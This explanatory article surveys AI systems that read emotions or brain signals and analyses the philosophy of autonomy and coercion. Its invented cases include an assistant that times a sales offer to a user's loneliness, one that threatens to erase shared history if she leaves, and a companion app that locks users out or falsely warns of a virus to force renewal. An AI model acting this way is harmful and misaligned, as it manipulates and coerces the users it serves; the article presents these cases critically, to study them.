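# Human autonomy and AI systems that adapt to a person's brain signals or emotions

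## How AI systems read and respond to a person's mental state

A state-adaptive system is an AI system that estimates a person's current mental or emotional state and changes its behaviour accordingly. Examples include a tutoring program that slows down when its user is overloaded, a brain implant that adjusts its electrical current in response to the brain rhythms it records and, more loosely, a chat assistant that softens its tone with an unhappy user. These systems can base their estimates on what people type, how they sound, how their faces move, or readings from sensors on the skin, on the scalp or inside the skull. Much of this work belongs to affective computing. The field's standard definition, from the computer scientist Rosalind Picard, covers deliberately influencing emotions as well as detecting them.

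Such systems can affect human autonomy, a person's ability to govern their life by their own choices and values. Knowing how someone feels can help a nurse care for them or a con artist deceive them. Philosophers disagree about where support ends and coercion or manipulation begins, but the answer depends partly on what a system can detect, how often it is wrong, and what it does with the result.

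### The closed loop

Most of these systems run in a closed loop, in which they sense a person's state, act, observe the effect and adjust their next action. The idea is older than current AI. *Analyzing Passive BCI Signals to Control Adaptive Automation Devices* describes the first brain-based version, which Pope and colleagues built. A computer calculated an index of engagement from the user's brain activity and used it to divide tracking tasks between person and machine.

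*Neuroadaptive technology enables implicit cursor control based on medial prefrontal cortex activity* (Zander, Krol and colleagues, 2016) describes a simple loop in which a person's brain activity guided a cursor. Participants watched the cursor jump between points on a grid with a target in one corner. Electrodes on the scalp recorded their brains' electrical activity, a method called electroencephalography (EEG).

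1. Sensing. After each jump the system took the signal from 64 electrodes, between 50 and 450 milliseconds after the cursor moved.
2. State estimate. Software that the researchers had calibrated on that participant sorted the brain response into one of two classes, roughly "good move" and "bad move".
3. Choice of response. The system picked the next jump at random from up to eight directions, with a probability attached to each.
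4. Observation. The new jump set off a new brain response, which the electrodes recorded in turn.
5. Learning. Each verdict raised or lowered the probability of the direction just tried, so that the cursor drifted towards moves that had produced "good" responses.

A cursor moving at random on a grid of six by six points needed 90 jumps on average to reach the target. The loop needed 23, and a simulated cursor given the target from the start needed 14. The participants did not know they were steering anything. Some individual readings were wrong, but a loop can tolerate considerable error in single readings as long as the errors are not all in the same direction.

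The fifth step needs a rule for scoring outcomes, which designers call a reward function. In the cursor experiment, the score came from the participant's own reaction. The same five steps and sensing equipment would also work if the score were minutes of use or completed purchases.

Loops also differ in how much information they keep about the user. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things that product descriptions tend to conflate. In customisation, the user sets the options. In adaptation, the system reacts to the moment, as when a robot lowers its voice in a quiet room, and it need not keep any record of the individual. Personalisation relies on a lasting model of one person. The cursor loop built such a model from only eight numbers.

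### Words and voices

Accuracy figures in this field depend heavily on what counts as the right answer. Developers mostly train emotion software on labels from third parties, who read a text or listen to a recording and judge what the writer or speaker seems to feel. The software's output can match those labels even when they differ from what the person felt.

*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared the emotion labels that human annotators and large language models gave to texts with labels from the writers themselves. Neither group matched the writers' labels faithfully, although the models did better than the humans in nearly every comparison. A model can therefore outperform human readers and still be an unreliable judge of what a writer felt.

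Models that read emotion from a voice can show almost no agreement with what speakers say they feel. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) compared the output of models trained on observers' labels with speakers' own ratings of valence (negative to positive) and activation (calm to excited), using a measure of agreement where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. On unscripted monologues, the audio model scored 0.48 for activation against observers' ratings but 0.03 against the speakers' own. Agreement with speakers' ratings was higher for valence, at around 0.3, and the models that used the words mostly did somewhat better than the one that used the sound.

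The same researchers found much higher agreement on valence, between 0.6 and 0.8, for passages about matters of great personal significance to the speaker. For trivial passages in the monologues, agreement fell to almost nothing. A language model assigned the significance scores and the researchers only spot-checked them, so the exact boundary between significant and trivial passages is uncertain. But if the pattern holds, these systems read people best when those people are talking about what matters most to them.

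Emotion recognition produces modest results in live conversation. Dragut, Lacuesta and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents*, had 20 people each hold two conversations of about five minutes with a talking robot, and asked them afterwards what they had felt. A language model that analysed the users' words matched the self-reports 45% of the time. Always answering "happiness" would have scored 35%, because people reported happiness after 14 of the 40 conversations. The model correctly identified happiness in 12 of those 14, but missed seven of the eight conversations in which users said they had felt attentive and seven of the nine in which they had felt calm. It also tended to confuse the topic with the feeling, so a user who cheerfully recounted a past fright could be labelled frightened.

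### The dispute over faces

Facial expressions have attracted the most commercial interest and the longest debate. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence for what they called the common view, that facial movements reveal six familiar emotions, as a scowl reveals anger or a smile happiness. Companies were then selling software based on this view. They argued that a facial movement can diagnose an emotion only if it is reliable (people who are angry usually scowl) and specific (people who are not angry rarely do) across situations and cultures. They found that people scowl when angry more often than chance, but not nearly often enough for a scowl to be a reliable sign of anger. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, Barrett put the average at about 25% of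 the time and added that people also scowl when they are concentrating.

Other psychologists thought this too pessimistic. In a companion article, described in the Association for Psychological Science's summary of the journal issue, *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Alan Cowen and three colleagues argued that the trouble lay in studying only six emotions and only the face. They expected models that covered more than 20 emotions and included voice, posture and context to capture much more. *Emotions Do Reliably Co-Occur With Predicted Facial Signals* (Witkower, Rule and Tracy, 2023) reinterpreted a 2021 meta-analysis that had found no meaningful link between felt emotions and facial expressions, arguing that the same results showed a reliable one. The two camps are partly answering different questions. A link between faces and feelings can be real, and large by the standards of psychology,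 but still too imprecise to show what one person feels at one moment, which is what an adaptive system needs to detect.

Recent tests on unposed faces favour the sceptics on that narrower point. They matter because, as *Faking It Isn't Making It* (2025) argues, posed and exaggerated faces fail to capture real expressions, and much of the older research relied on them. In the robot conversations, the facial software was right 23.8% of the time on the emotions it could recognise, against 16.7% for guessing. By the study's own counts, that is five correct answers out of 21, where guessing would yield three or four. Dragut and colleagues say the software failed because people talking to a machine looked stern while they concentrated, and it mistook this "poker face" for disgust or anger.

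The study *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025) shows a different failure. In the experiment's most uncomfortable condition, 24 passengers rode in an automated car that drove in a dynamic style and met a crossing pedestrian. The emotion recognition software registered a neutral face throughout for 15 of them. The researchers checked and found that it had not missed any visible reactions. The passengers' faces did not show their unease, so a better camera would not have detected it.

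### Sensors on the body and in the brain

Sensors on the skin can detect reactions that a person's face hides. But a faster pulse or a rise in skin conductance indicates only that the body is aroused, not whether the cause is fear, delight or climbing stairs, so a wristband's accuracy depends heavily on what else its wearer is doing. *Human-Avatar Symbiosis for the Treatment of Auditory Verbal Hallucinations in Schizophrenia* describes brain signals as closer to the origin of an emotion than heart rate, skin conductance or muscle tension, but notes that they are hard to record in everyday settings and hard to interpret without fitting the software to the individual.

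EEG is fast and requires no behaviour from the user. It can detect mental workload, or whether an event matched what the person expected, as it did in the cursor experiment. *Modeling User Preferences via Brain-Computer Interfacing* (2024) reports that brain responses to images correlated with people's stated liking closely enough to train software to estimate preferences from the brain signal alone. Sometimes the inferred and stated preferences disagreed. The disagreement alone cannot show whether the signal had captured something the person would not or could not report, or the software had simply made a mistake.

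Most scalp recordings have two limits. First, brain patterns vary widely between people, and *Brain-Machine Interfaces & Information Retrieval Challenges and Opportunities* (2025) stresses that a system therefore has to calibrate itself to each user. Second, the same pattern can have several meanings. One associated with frustration might mean that the user needs help, wants a different task or is in physical discomfort. Shenderuk-Zhidkov and Hramov (2026), in *Large Language Models as a Semantic Interface and Ethical Mediator*, consider a design in which a brain-computer interface (a device that records brain activity and exchanges signals with a computer) passes its output to a language model. The model chooses an interpretation from context, and its fluent answer can hide how ambiguous the signal was.

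Implants record far more detail from a far smaller area. *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, a 2026 essay on AI and neural interfaces, describes a system that turned a paralysed person's attempts to speak into text at 62 words a minute, with a word error rate of 23.8%. The electrodes were in regions that control movement, so they picked up speech the person was trying to produce. According to the essay, they did not pick up private thoughts, which involve other regions. What an implant can reveal therefore depends on where the surgeon places it.

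### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a company builds a distress detector whose results are better than most of those above. It flags 80% of the people who are distressed (80% sensitivity) and leaves alone 80% of those who are not (80% specificity). The company runs it on 1,000 users, 10% of whom are distressed.

Of the 100 distressed users, the detector flags 80. Of the 900 others, it wrongly flags 20%, which is 180. It raises 260 alarms in all, and 80 of them are right:

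P(distressed | alarm) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 31%

If 10% of users are distressed, and a detector correctly classifies 80% of them and 80% of everyone else, more than two in three of its alarms will be false. Most are false because users who aren't distressed far outnumber those who are. The share of alarms that are correct therefore depends on the base rate, the percentage of users who are distressed. It would be 80% if half the users were distressed, but only about 4% if 1% were. At a 10% base rate, detecting every distressed user would raise the share only from 31% to 36%, because the number of false alarms would stay the same. If the detector still caught 80% of distressed users, it would have to correctly classify more than 91% of the others for true alarms to outnumber false ones.

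The detector is much more reliable when it does not flag a user as distressed. Of the 740 users it does not flag, 720 are not distressed. A system that acts only when there is no flag, for example by not interrupting the user, can therefore rely on the detector more safely than a system that acts on flags.

Repeated readings can help too, if their errors are independent. In that case, a second alarm for the same person raises the probability of distress from 31% to 64%. This is why the cursor loop could work with imperfect readings. But errors about a person's mood are often not independent. Someone who frowns when concentrating will also frown at the second reading, and the system will make the same mistake with higher confidence.

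### What people use today

A chat assistant built on a large language model doesn't need a separate emotion detector, because the tone of the user's words already shapes its reply. Developers can also add an explicit estimate of the user's mental state. The robot that Dragut and colleagues tested ran on a commercial language model, which reviewed the user's mood every three turns. A second set of instructions set a target emotion for the model to evoke and barred it from naming that emotion to the user. The system's weak point was adapting its responses. When users grew frustrated, it sometimes failed to change course, and they resorted to one-word answers or abruptly changed the subject.

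Some consumer devices already responded to mood when Steinert and Friedrich (2019) wrote *Wired Emotions*, which listed products from the Japanese company Neurowear: headphones that choose music to suit the wearer's mood, and a wearable camera that takes a picture when the wearer is emotionally engaged. Steinert and Friedrich judged that brain-based emotion detection did not yet transfer smoothly to most everyday settings. Laboratory systems have since adapted to other states, such as mental load. *Enhancing learning experiences* describes an EEG system that changes the speed of a lesson in real time according to how hard the learner's brain is working.

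The clearest medical case is adaptive deep brain stimulation. In the conventional treatment for Parkinson's disease, electrodes deep in the brain deliver a constant current, which relieves symptoms but can cause involuntary movements and mood changes. The adaptive version also records brain activity, typically a rhythm of 13 to 30 cycles a second in the subthalamic nucleus, and adjusts the current as that rhythm strengthens or weakens. *JAMA Neurology* published a nonrandomized trial of its long-term use in 2025. These systems respond to a pattern tied to movement, not a feeling, but *Superintelligence, Superintimate* notes that adaptive stimulation for depression already acts on circuits involved in mood. The essay also explains that fatigue, a change of medication or a worn electrode can shift the signal away from what the software learned. The software can then misread the signal with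 high confidence and deliver the wrong current without anyone having decided on it.

### Systems that ask the brain questions

The system can also provoke a brain signal instead of waiting for one, which Krol and Zander (2019) call cognitive probing in *Cognitive and Affective Probing for Neuroergonomics*. A probe is anything the computer does, such as playing a sound or showing a notification or a line of text, that it then uses to learn from the user's brain response, even if it had another reason for doing it. Because the computer controls when the probe occurs, it can separate the probe's effect from the person's other brain activity, much as an experimenter does. Every jump of the cursor on the grid was also a probe.

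Some probes are obvious, such as a series of odd sounds played to test how busy someone is. Others can go unnoticed during normal use. A computer could detect that workload rises whenever a certain kind of notification appears, and work out a rule to hold those notifications back at busy moments. Affective probing applies the method to emotions. Krol and Zander's example, which they present as speculative, is an electronic novel that uses its own passages as probes. It would monitor the reader's brain activity at each passage, infer which character is the favourite, and rewrite later chapters to alter the reader's experience.

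Probing can make it harder for a person to withhold information. In experiments that reconstructed language from brain scans, participants could disrupt the reconstruction by deliberately thinking of something else. But Krol and Zander warn that people may be unable to suppress their responses to a probe, and may not know that one has taken place. According to the final report of the German research project behind this work, the DFG's *The Reality and Limitations of Implicit Control based on Passive Brain-Computer Interfacing*, the team decoded people's value judgements from brain activity without their being aware of it. A system that probes for emotion also has to cause some, and if it then amplifies whatever gets the strongest response, the emotion can keep intensifying. Krol and Zander want safeguards against feedback loops that drive emotions to extremes.

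### Ana and her earbuds

Four versions of an invented case illustrate the different things a system can do with an estimate of a person's mental state. Ana wears earbuds that estimate her mood and attention. Her AI assistant, which she has used for a long time, receives these estimates. Like all such estimates, they are sometimes wrong.

- In version A, the assistant suggests a break when the estimate indicates that she is tired.
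- In version B, the assistant has a sales offer for her. It holds the offer back until the estimate indicates that she is lonely, and then presents it.
- In version C, Ana wants to stop using the assistant. It threatens to erase their shared history if she leaves.
- In version D, the device alters her mood directly, by stimulation.

Steinert and Friedrich distinguish monitoring an emotional state, influencing it from outside, and stimulating it directly. The earbuds monitor Ana in every version, but only version D stimulates her brain. The first two versions can use the same sensors and software and have the same error rate, and differ only in what the assistant does with its estimate of her state. The threat in version C would work without an estimate, though an estimate could help the assistant time it.

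## What autonomy requires

Whether Ana's assistant supports her autonomy when it suggests a break depends on what autonomy is. Philosophers disagree about that, but they mostly agree that it means governing oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes this as acting on desires and values that belong to one's authentic self and are not simply imposed by others.

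Autonomy requires competence and authenticity. Competence includes being able to reason, control oneself and carry out a decision. Authenticity means that the desires and values behind the decision are one's own. Someone raised in a cult may reason very well but lack authenticity because its leader drilled her values into her. A person can also be autonomous in general but not in one respect, like a smoker who runs her own life but cannot stop smoking.

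Autonomy is different from privacy and wellbeing. If Ana's earbuds secretly sent her mood record to a company that never acted on it, they would invade her privacy without changing any of her choices. A device that never shared her data could still steer her choices. In Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People’s Privacy?*, the ethicist Nita Farahany says her concern has moved from the data that leave a brain device to what happens on the device itself. An autonomous choice can also harm a person's wellbeing, as may happen when a patient refuses life-saving treatment. Many philosophers count autonomy as one ingredient of a good life, but a device can make someone happier while reducing her autonomy.

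### Approving of one's own desires

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt approached the problem through addiction. An addict has a first-order desire to take the drug, but he may also have desires about his desires. If he wants a certain first-order desire to be the one that moves him to act, Frankfurt calls that a second-order volition. On his account, a person's will is free when it conforms to his second-order volitions and he identifies with them wholeheartedly. The unwilling addict's will is not free by this standard. In a passage quoted in Pomona College course notes, Frankfurt allows him to say that what moves him is "a force other than his own".

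Frankfurt was writing about free will, but other philosophers adopted his account as a model of autonomy. Gerald Dworkin combined a similar condition, that people identify with the desires that move them, with a second one, that others have not manipulated them into doing so. Identifying with a desire is hard to define. Merely acknowledging the desire is too weak a test, since an addict can do that, and endorsing it is too strong, since a short-tempered man may dislike his temper and still be fully responsible for it. Dworkin later dropped the identification requirement and asked only that people be able to ask whether they identify with a desire, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* explain. Walker and Mackenzie, in *Neurotechnologies, relational autonomy, and authenticity*, accept either endorsement or acknowledgment.

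Lena, an invented patient, has been depressed for years and agrees to a brain implant that lifts her mood. Six months later her doctor asks whether she wants to keep it, and she says it is the best thing that ever happened to her. She passes Frankfurt's test because she wants to feel as she does and wants those feelings to guide her. But the implant may have caused her approval as well as her good mood.

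The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) makes the general objection that someone could manipulate a person's brain so that she endorsed her motives, and even so that her endorsements responded well to reasons. Asking whether Lena approves of her approval doesn't help, because the implant could have produced that second approval too. Dworkin's condition about manipulation is more promising, but it requires a way to tell which influences on her approval are acceptable.

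### Where a desire came from

John Christman's answer is to look at how the desire developed. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, sets out the conditions that Christman proposed in 1991. In slightly simpler words, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

1. she did not resist its development while paying attention to the process, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention;
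2. nothing that inhibits self-reflection explains her lack of resistance;
3. her self-reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Lena meets the first condition, since she agreed to the implant knowing it would change her mood. The second is harder to judge. If she can still take the implant's drawbacks seriously, her good mood has not inhibited her reflection. But if the device responds to each doubt with a pulse that removes it, we can learn very little from her approval.

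Under Christman's conditions, a desire can have outside causes and still be a person's own, provided she would accept the way it came about and can judge that with her ability to reflect intact. A love of music that began with a parent's piano lessons can meet these conditions, although the child had no say in the lessons. If outside causes were enough to make a desire foreign, no desire would be anyone's own, because nobody chooses her genes or her upbringing, just as Lena did not choose her depression. Some philosophers, called incompatibilists, accept a version of this argument and hold that people cannot govern themselves if events beyond their control determine all their motives.

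This answer depends on the idea of intact reflection, and critics doubt that anyone can define that without already relying on a notion of autonomy. The idea is also hard to apply in Lena's case. Her doctor could switch the implant off and ask her again, but depression distorts judgement too, so neither of her answers would be neutral.

Christman's later version, which *Autonomous by default* (Quante, 2012) quotes in full, helps somewhat. It still requires competence. It also requires that the person would not be alienated from a value or commitment if she reflected on how it arose, at length, under a variety of conditions and without distortion. Being alienated from it means feeling and judging that it cannot belong in an acceptable story of her life. If Lena approved of the implant on good days and bad ones, and with the current at several strengths, her approval would be less likely to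 be the effect of one setting.

Quante objects that Christman's test is too lenient if only deep alienation counts against autonomy. Lena might feel a persistent unease about her new cheerfulness without ever wanting to disown it. Quante would instead presume that people are autonomous and look for specific reasons to think otherwise. That seems the better rule for a clinic, because otherwise anyone with an implant would have to prove that her opinions were her own, which people without implants never have to do.

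### Options and other people

The philosopher Joseph Raz thought autonomy depends on a person's circumstances as well as what goes on in their mind. *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics* (Davradou and Wood, 2000) lists his three conditions: appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence, which for Raz means freedom from coercion and manipulation by others.

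Raz's best-known example is a man who has fallen into a pit. In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall supposes that the man fell by bad luck, so nobody coerced or tricked him. His mind may work perfectly, but he has only trivial choices left and cannot lead his life on his own terms. Wall then imagines someone who happens to have exactly the life she wants but cannot control whether she has it. She is content, yet she lacks something that matters to autonomy.

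Lena's approval is not enough to show that these conditions are met. It also matters whether she can turn the current down, have the implant removed or go back to another treatment, and who decides what mood the device aims for. If the manufacturer tuned it to make patients more willing to renew a subscription, Lena might love the result and still not be independent.

More options do not always increase autonomy. Wall points out that enticing options can lead people to make choices they would have rejected beforehand. A dial that let Lena raise her mood whenever she liked might be such an option.

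Other philosophers argue that autonomy also depends on relationships. *Personal autonomy according to Catriona Mackenzie's relational theory of autonomy* describes Mackenzie's theory as grouping seven conditions along three axes. Self-determination covers a person's freedoms and opportunities. Self-governance covers competence and authenticity. Self-authorization covers whether people regard themselves as entitled to decide and answer for their own lives, which depends partly on whether others treat them that way. If Lena's family and doctors blamed every complaint she made on a faulty setting, she might stop trusting her own judgement, even if the implant worked well.

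The relational view can also be used to defend devices that adjust themselves. *Identifying Relational Applications of Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment Resistant Depression* (2023) reports the worry that adaptive stimulation undermines patients' autonomy by changing their brain states automatically, and the reply that autonomy depends on relationships anyway. In *Neurotechnology ethics and relational agency*, Goering, Brown and Klein draw on disability theory to describe neural devices as a kind of assistance with agency. They are right that a person can need help and still run her own life. But an adaptive stimulator may act before a patient notices anything to object to, so she may not be able to challenge it as she could a human helper.

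### The TRICK criteria

In *Neural Implants and the TRICK to Autonomy*, Kiener and Douglas try to turn these concerns into criteria that can be used in medicine. The TRICK criteria are transparency, rationality, irresistibility and consent kinetics. The first three come from the debate about nudges, which alter choices by changing how options are presented, without forbidding any option or making it much more burdensome. They test the criteria on invented patients with two invented implants. NeuroGuard predicts epileptic seizures and prevents them with electrical pulses, and EmoTune evens out extreme moods.

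Transparency helps Maria, whose NeuroGuard app tells her about each intervention and lets her veto it. Her seizures fall from one a week to one or two a year, and she has more control over her life. But warnings of an approaching seizure make Maya so anxious that she turns them off after talking with her doctors. Daniel uses his control over his device to seek ever deeper calm until the search dominates his life. Kiener and Douglas conclude that users should know what an implant does in general, but should hear about individual interventions only when that helps them govern their lives.

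The rationality requirement is just as hard to apply mechanically. Robert, who has bipolar disorder, is considering a stressful job far from his family and therapist. Whenever he starts to worry about it, his EmoTune implant calms him, so he takes the job and his health suffers. The implant suppressed feelings that gave him important information. Taylor also uses EmoTune to suppress emotions, but only temporarily, to get through therapy after a trauma. Taylor's loss of feeling is similar to Robert's, but it leads to more autonomy later.

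An influence that is hard to resist can serve a person's own aims, even though it looks like a threat to autonomy. Alex's implant gives him a strong urge to rest when studying is about to bring on a seizure. He wants to avoid seizures and might ignore a gentler prompt. Kiener and Douglas therefore treat irresistibility as a warning sign that calls for a closer look.

Consent kinetics is most directly relevant to Lena. Victor, a pianist with bipolar disorder, agrees to EmoTune, an implant that steadies his moods but also ends his passion for music. Later it begins to impair his dexterity. He could switch to a treatment that would not affect his hands, but he no longer cares about playing, so he consents to continue with EmoTune. Although he is well informed and would pass a standard test of decision-making capacity, Kiener and Douglas think it would be reckless for his doctors simply to accept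 his consent, because the implant removed the value that would have made him object.

Kiener and Douglas reach the same conclusion about a variant in which Victor gives up a drug that controls a tremor in his hand, because he no longer minds playing badly. Doctors usually ask few questions when a patient withdraws consent, but here they should ask more. Kiener and Douglas suggest having several conversations over time, or weakening or pausing the implant while he decides. Doctors could also ask him before the operation how they should handle his later decisions.

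Asking Victor beforehand avoids pausing the device, which could bring back the illness that clouded his judgement. But it also gives the earlier Victor a say over a later one who may have changed his mind for good reasons. On this view, Lena's approval still counts, but it is weaker evidence than approval from someone whose judgement the device has not affected. Her doctors should check whether she has lost anything she used to care about. Whether stimulating her brain might also violate a right to mental integrity is a separate question.

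### A piano that seemed to play itself

A person's sense of control over a device can differ from their actual control. Nancy Smith, who was paralysed from the neck down after a car crash, took part in a trial of a brain-computer interface that let her play simple melodies by imagining pressing keys on a screen. Scientific American quotes her as saying, "It felt like the keys just automatically hit themselves". One of her implants was in the posterior parietal cortex, a region involved in planning. According to Richard Andersen, who led the trial, the system had learned to detect her intention to play hundreds of milliseconds before she consciously tried to.

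Smith had wanted to play the tune, and the interface let her make music again. By most of the accounts above, the interface increased her autonomy, although it took away the feeling of pressing the keys. *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy* (Laitinen and Sahlgren, 2021) also distinguishes autonomy from the sense of autonomy, which can be mistaken.

Other patients felt more in charge. Kiener and Douglas quote one who said of an implant, "I felt more in control when I used the device", and who liked being able to turn it on or off. Another felt able to do anything. The gain may be large and real for someone who has lived with unpredictable seizures, but a patient's feeling of being able to do anything is not good evidence that they can.

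A user could also make the opposite mistake, which may be more troubling, and accept as her own an action that the machine had largely chosen. Matt Angle, who runs the implant company Paradromics, says AI lets users choose how much agency to trade for speed, and wonders whether people who hand over control will "just begin to feel that that was what they wanted in the first place". One volunteer who cannot speak already uses a Neuralink implant with the chatbot Grok, which drafts replies so that he can talk at about normal speed. Farahany suspects that a chatbot through which a person communicates with everyone else would shape what he says and eventually who he is.

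It also lets him keep up with a conversation, which matters a great deal because he cannot speak. His autonomy depends heavily on how easily he can reject a draft. If writing his own reply takes so long that the conversation moves on, he will tend to accept whatever Grok offers.

### Whether a machine can disrespect anyone

Laitinen and Sahlgren think that AI systems that are not moral agents cannot literally respect or disrespect anyone, because only an agent that can have duties can do either. On their view, if a chatbot did put words in this man's mouth, it would not literally have disrespected him. But such systems, unlike a falling rock, can still be criticized, and Laitinen and Sahlgren apply what they call ought-to-be norms to them. For example, a clock ought to show the right time and a heart ought to pump blood, although neither has a duty to do so.

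To work out what the norms require, they first ask what a human in the machine's position would owe the person affected. A human assistant has a duty not to manipulate Ana, so an AI assistant ought to be such that it does not manipulate her. The resulting duties fall on people, including the engineers who build the system, the companies that sell it and the legislators who regulate it.

The view is practical because it doesn't require agreement about machine minds. Laitinen and Sahlgren leave open that some future system might be a moral agent with duties of its own. The comparison with clocks is weakest for systems that learn, because a closed-loop system can develop a way of influencing people that no designer chose. But the norms depend on how a system affects people's autonomy, so they still apply when nobody intended the effect. Developers therefore have to look for such effects as well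 as avoid designing them.

### Ana's break

In version A, the assistant supports Ana's autonomy, provided she knows that the earbuds estimate her tiredness and can easily ignore the suggestion or turn it off. The suggestion gives her information without removing any options. If she looked back on how she came to take a break, she would probably not disown any part of the process. The suggestion also serves no purpose that has to be hidden, which fits Laitinen and Sahlgren's norm that a system should be able to declare its nudges openly when asked.

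Mistaken suggestions matter little as long as Ana checks each one against how she feels. They would matter much more if the assistant locked her screen, because it would be overruling her judgment about what is good for her. The conclusion about her autonomy would also change if her employer controlled the earbuds and timed her breaks to get the most work out of her.

An adaptive system can gradually weaken a person's autonomy even if no single suggestion does any harm. In *Situating Vulnerability*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) describe situations in which decisions gradually shift from users to an AI system, and note that heavy long-term users are often in such situations. Ana, a heavy long-term user, might stop noticing that she is tired and rest only when the system tells her to. An assistant that asked her how she felt before giving its own estimate would give her more practice in judging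 for herself.

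## When adapting to a person's state becomes coercion

In version C of Ana's case, she wants to stop using her assistant, and it threatens to erase their shared history if she does. That sounds coercive, but philosophers disagree about which threats are coercive and whether anything other than a threat can be.

Modern work on the question starts from a 1969 article by the philosopher Robert Nozick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* simplifies his conditions slightly. In plainer words, P coerces Q if and only if:

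1. P aims to keep Q from choosing some action;
2. P communicates a claim to Q;
3. the claim indicates that if Q takes the action, P will do something that makes taking it less desirable to Q than not taking it;
4. Q finds the claim credible;
5. Q does not take the action;
6. Q holds back partly to make P less likely to carry out the threat.

If the assistant is P and Ana believes its message, the first four conditions seem to hold. The last two depend on what she does. If she leaves anyway, Nozick would say that the assistant attempted coercion and failed. Other philosophers count the attempt itself as coercive, since whether it succeeds may depend only on the victim's mood that day. A state-adaptive system can wait to make a threat until the person is in a mood to give in, which is a good reason to judge its threats by more than their results.

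Nozick's list sets no minimum for how bad the threatened consequence must be, but Alan Wertheimer's 1987 book on coercion sets one with two tests. The proposal must be wrongful, meaning that refusing it would leave the person worse off than she ought to be, usually because someone violates her rights. She must also have no reasonable alternative to giving in. What counts as reasonable depends on the demand. Someone threatened with a beating may have no reasonable alternative to signing a contract, but refusing would still be a reasonable alternative to committing murder.

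Allen Wood's 2014 account of coercion depends only on the person's alternatives. A person is coerced if she does not choose the act at all, or chooses it because she has "no acceptable alternative" (quoted in *Manipulation*, Harrison's 2015 review of the book containing Wood's essay).

The two accounts can lead to different conclusions about the same event. Suppose a car detects that its driver is falling asleep and announces that it will pull over unless he takes a break. The car may well coerce him under Wood's formula, and someone could then argue that the coercion was justified. It probably does not coerce him under Wertheimer's, because nobody has a right to drive while falling asleep.

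### Force, compulsion and hard bargaining

Kiener's *Coercion*, an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes physical coercion, such as a nurse holding a patient down by force, from volitional coercion, such as a nurse threatening to lock a patient in his room unless he takes his pills. A threat works through the patient's own choice. Nozick discussed only threats, and many later philosophers followed him, although some still treat imprisonment as the standard case of coercion. Stimulating Ana's brain without her consent would be closer to force than to a threat, because it would not work through her choices.

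Coercion also differs from compulsion. Someone experiencing a craving or panic may be unable to do otherwise, whereas a robbery victim often thinks clearly and hands over her wallet because that is the sensible thing to do. Harry Frankfurt thought coercion had to be compulsive, meaning that the threat arouses a desire to avoid the penalty so strong that the victim complies whether or not she thinks it reasonable. Few philosophers have agreed, since a robber can also coerce a victim who stays calm.

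Hard bargaining is the most difficult practice to distinguish from coercion. Frankfurt's example, in the lecture handout *Coercion* (2026), is a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than before, but he has only made them a poorer offer. David Zimmerman considered whether the stronger party had prevented the weaker one from leaving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his example of an employer who offers very low pay to a destitute person on an island. The offer is coercive if he prevents anyone from building boats so that she can't leave, but if he isn't responsible for her situation, he may instead be exploiting her. Joan McGregor thought the use of power mattered more than its origin. In her view, the stronger party coerces the weaker one if she depends on it, it can influence whether she suffers a serious harm, and it takes advantage of this.

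Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018), in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, sort the ways in which software can steer people when its reward depends on what they do. Imagine a companion app whose software earns a reward whenever a user renews her subscription. It could:

- lock her out of her chats until she renews, which is coercion, because it restricts her options;
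- warn her falsely that her account has a virus that only renewal will remove, which is deception;
- offer her a discount that leaves both sides better off, which is trading;
- put a sad face next to the "cancel" button, which is nudging, because it plays on her biases without lying to her or changing the price.

The scheme shows which part of a decision the software acts on, but its category of coercion is very broad. Burr and colleagues count it as coercion whenever software denies access to an action or sets conditions on it, and they give a promotional video that the user cannot skip as a mild example. A price is also a condition on access, so by this definition most shops would coerce their customers. Someone who can close the page and do without the service has an acceptable alternative, so by Wood's formula nobody has coerced her.

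### The deleted memories

In both threats and offers, one party proposes to do something if and only if the other does something. They differ in whether the proposal makes a person worse off, and judging this requires a baseline situation for comparison.

Suppose a companion app has deleted two years of its memories of a user named Jonas, and the company offers to restore them for $30. Having them is worth $100 to him. If he pays, he ends up with $70 of value, and if he refuses, he ends up with nothing. He is better off paying, whatever the baseline is. But the baseline determines what the company has done to him:

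- If Jonas had no claim to the memories, perhaps because he deleted them himself by mistake, his baseline is $0. Refusing leaves him where he was and paying leaves him $70 better off, so the proposal is an offer.
- If he was entitled to them, perhaps because he had paid for permanent storage, his baseline is $100. He loses $30 by paying and $100 by refusing, so the proposal is a threat.

Nozick described the baseline as the normal or expected course of events, which could mean either what usually happens or what ought to happen. His best-known example is a slave owner who beats a slave every day and one day proposes to spare him if he performs some task. The proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens but a threat compared with what ought to happen, and threat is clearly the right description. The same problem would arise if the company deleted everyone's memories each January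 and sold them back. After a few years Jonas would expect the deletion, but that would not turn the sale into an offer.

When the two baselines differ, Nozick used whichever one the recipient prefers. Michael Gorr proposed using the recipient's preferences in every case. But people would prefer free electricity, so on that baseline a utility company would be threatening its customers whenever it asked them to pay their bills. Zimmerman's approach works better here. He asks what the person's situation would be without the proposer's special interference. If the company deleted the memories in order to sell them back, the proposal is coercive, because Jonas would still have them without its interference. If a fire destroyed the server and recovery is expensive, the company is making an offer.

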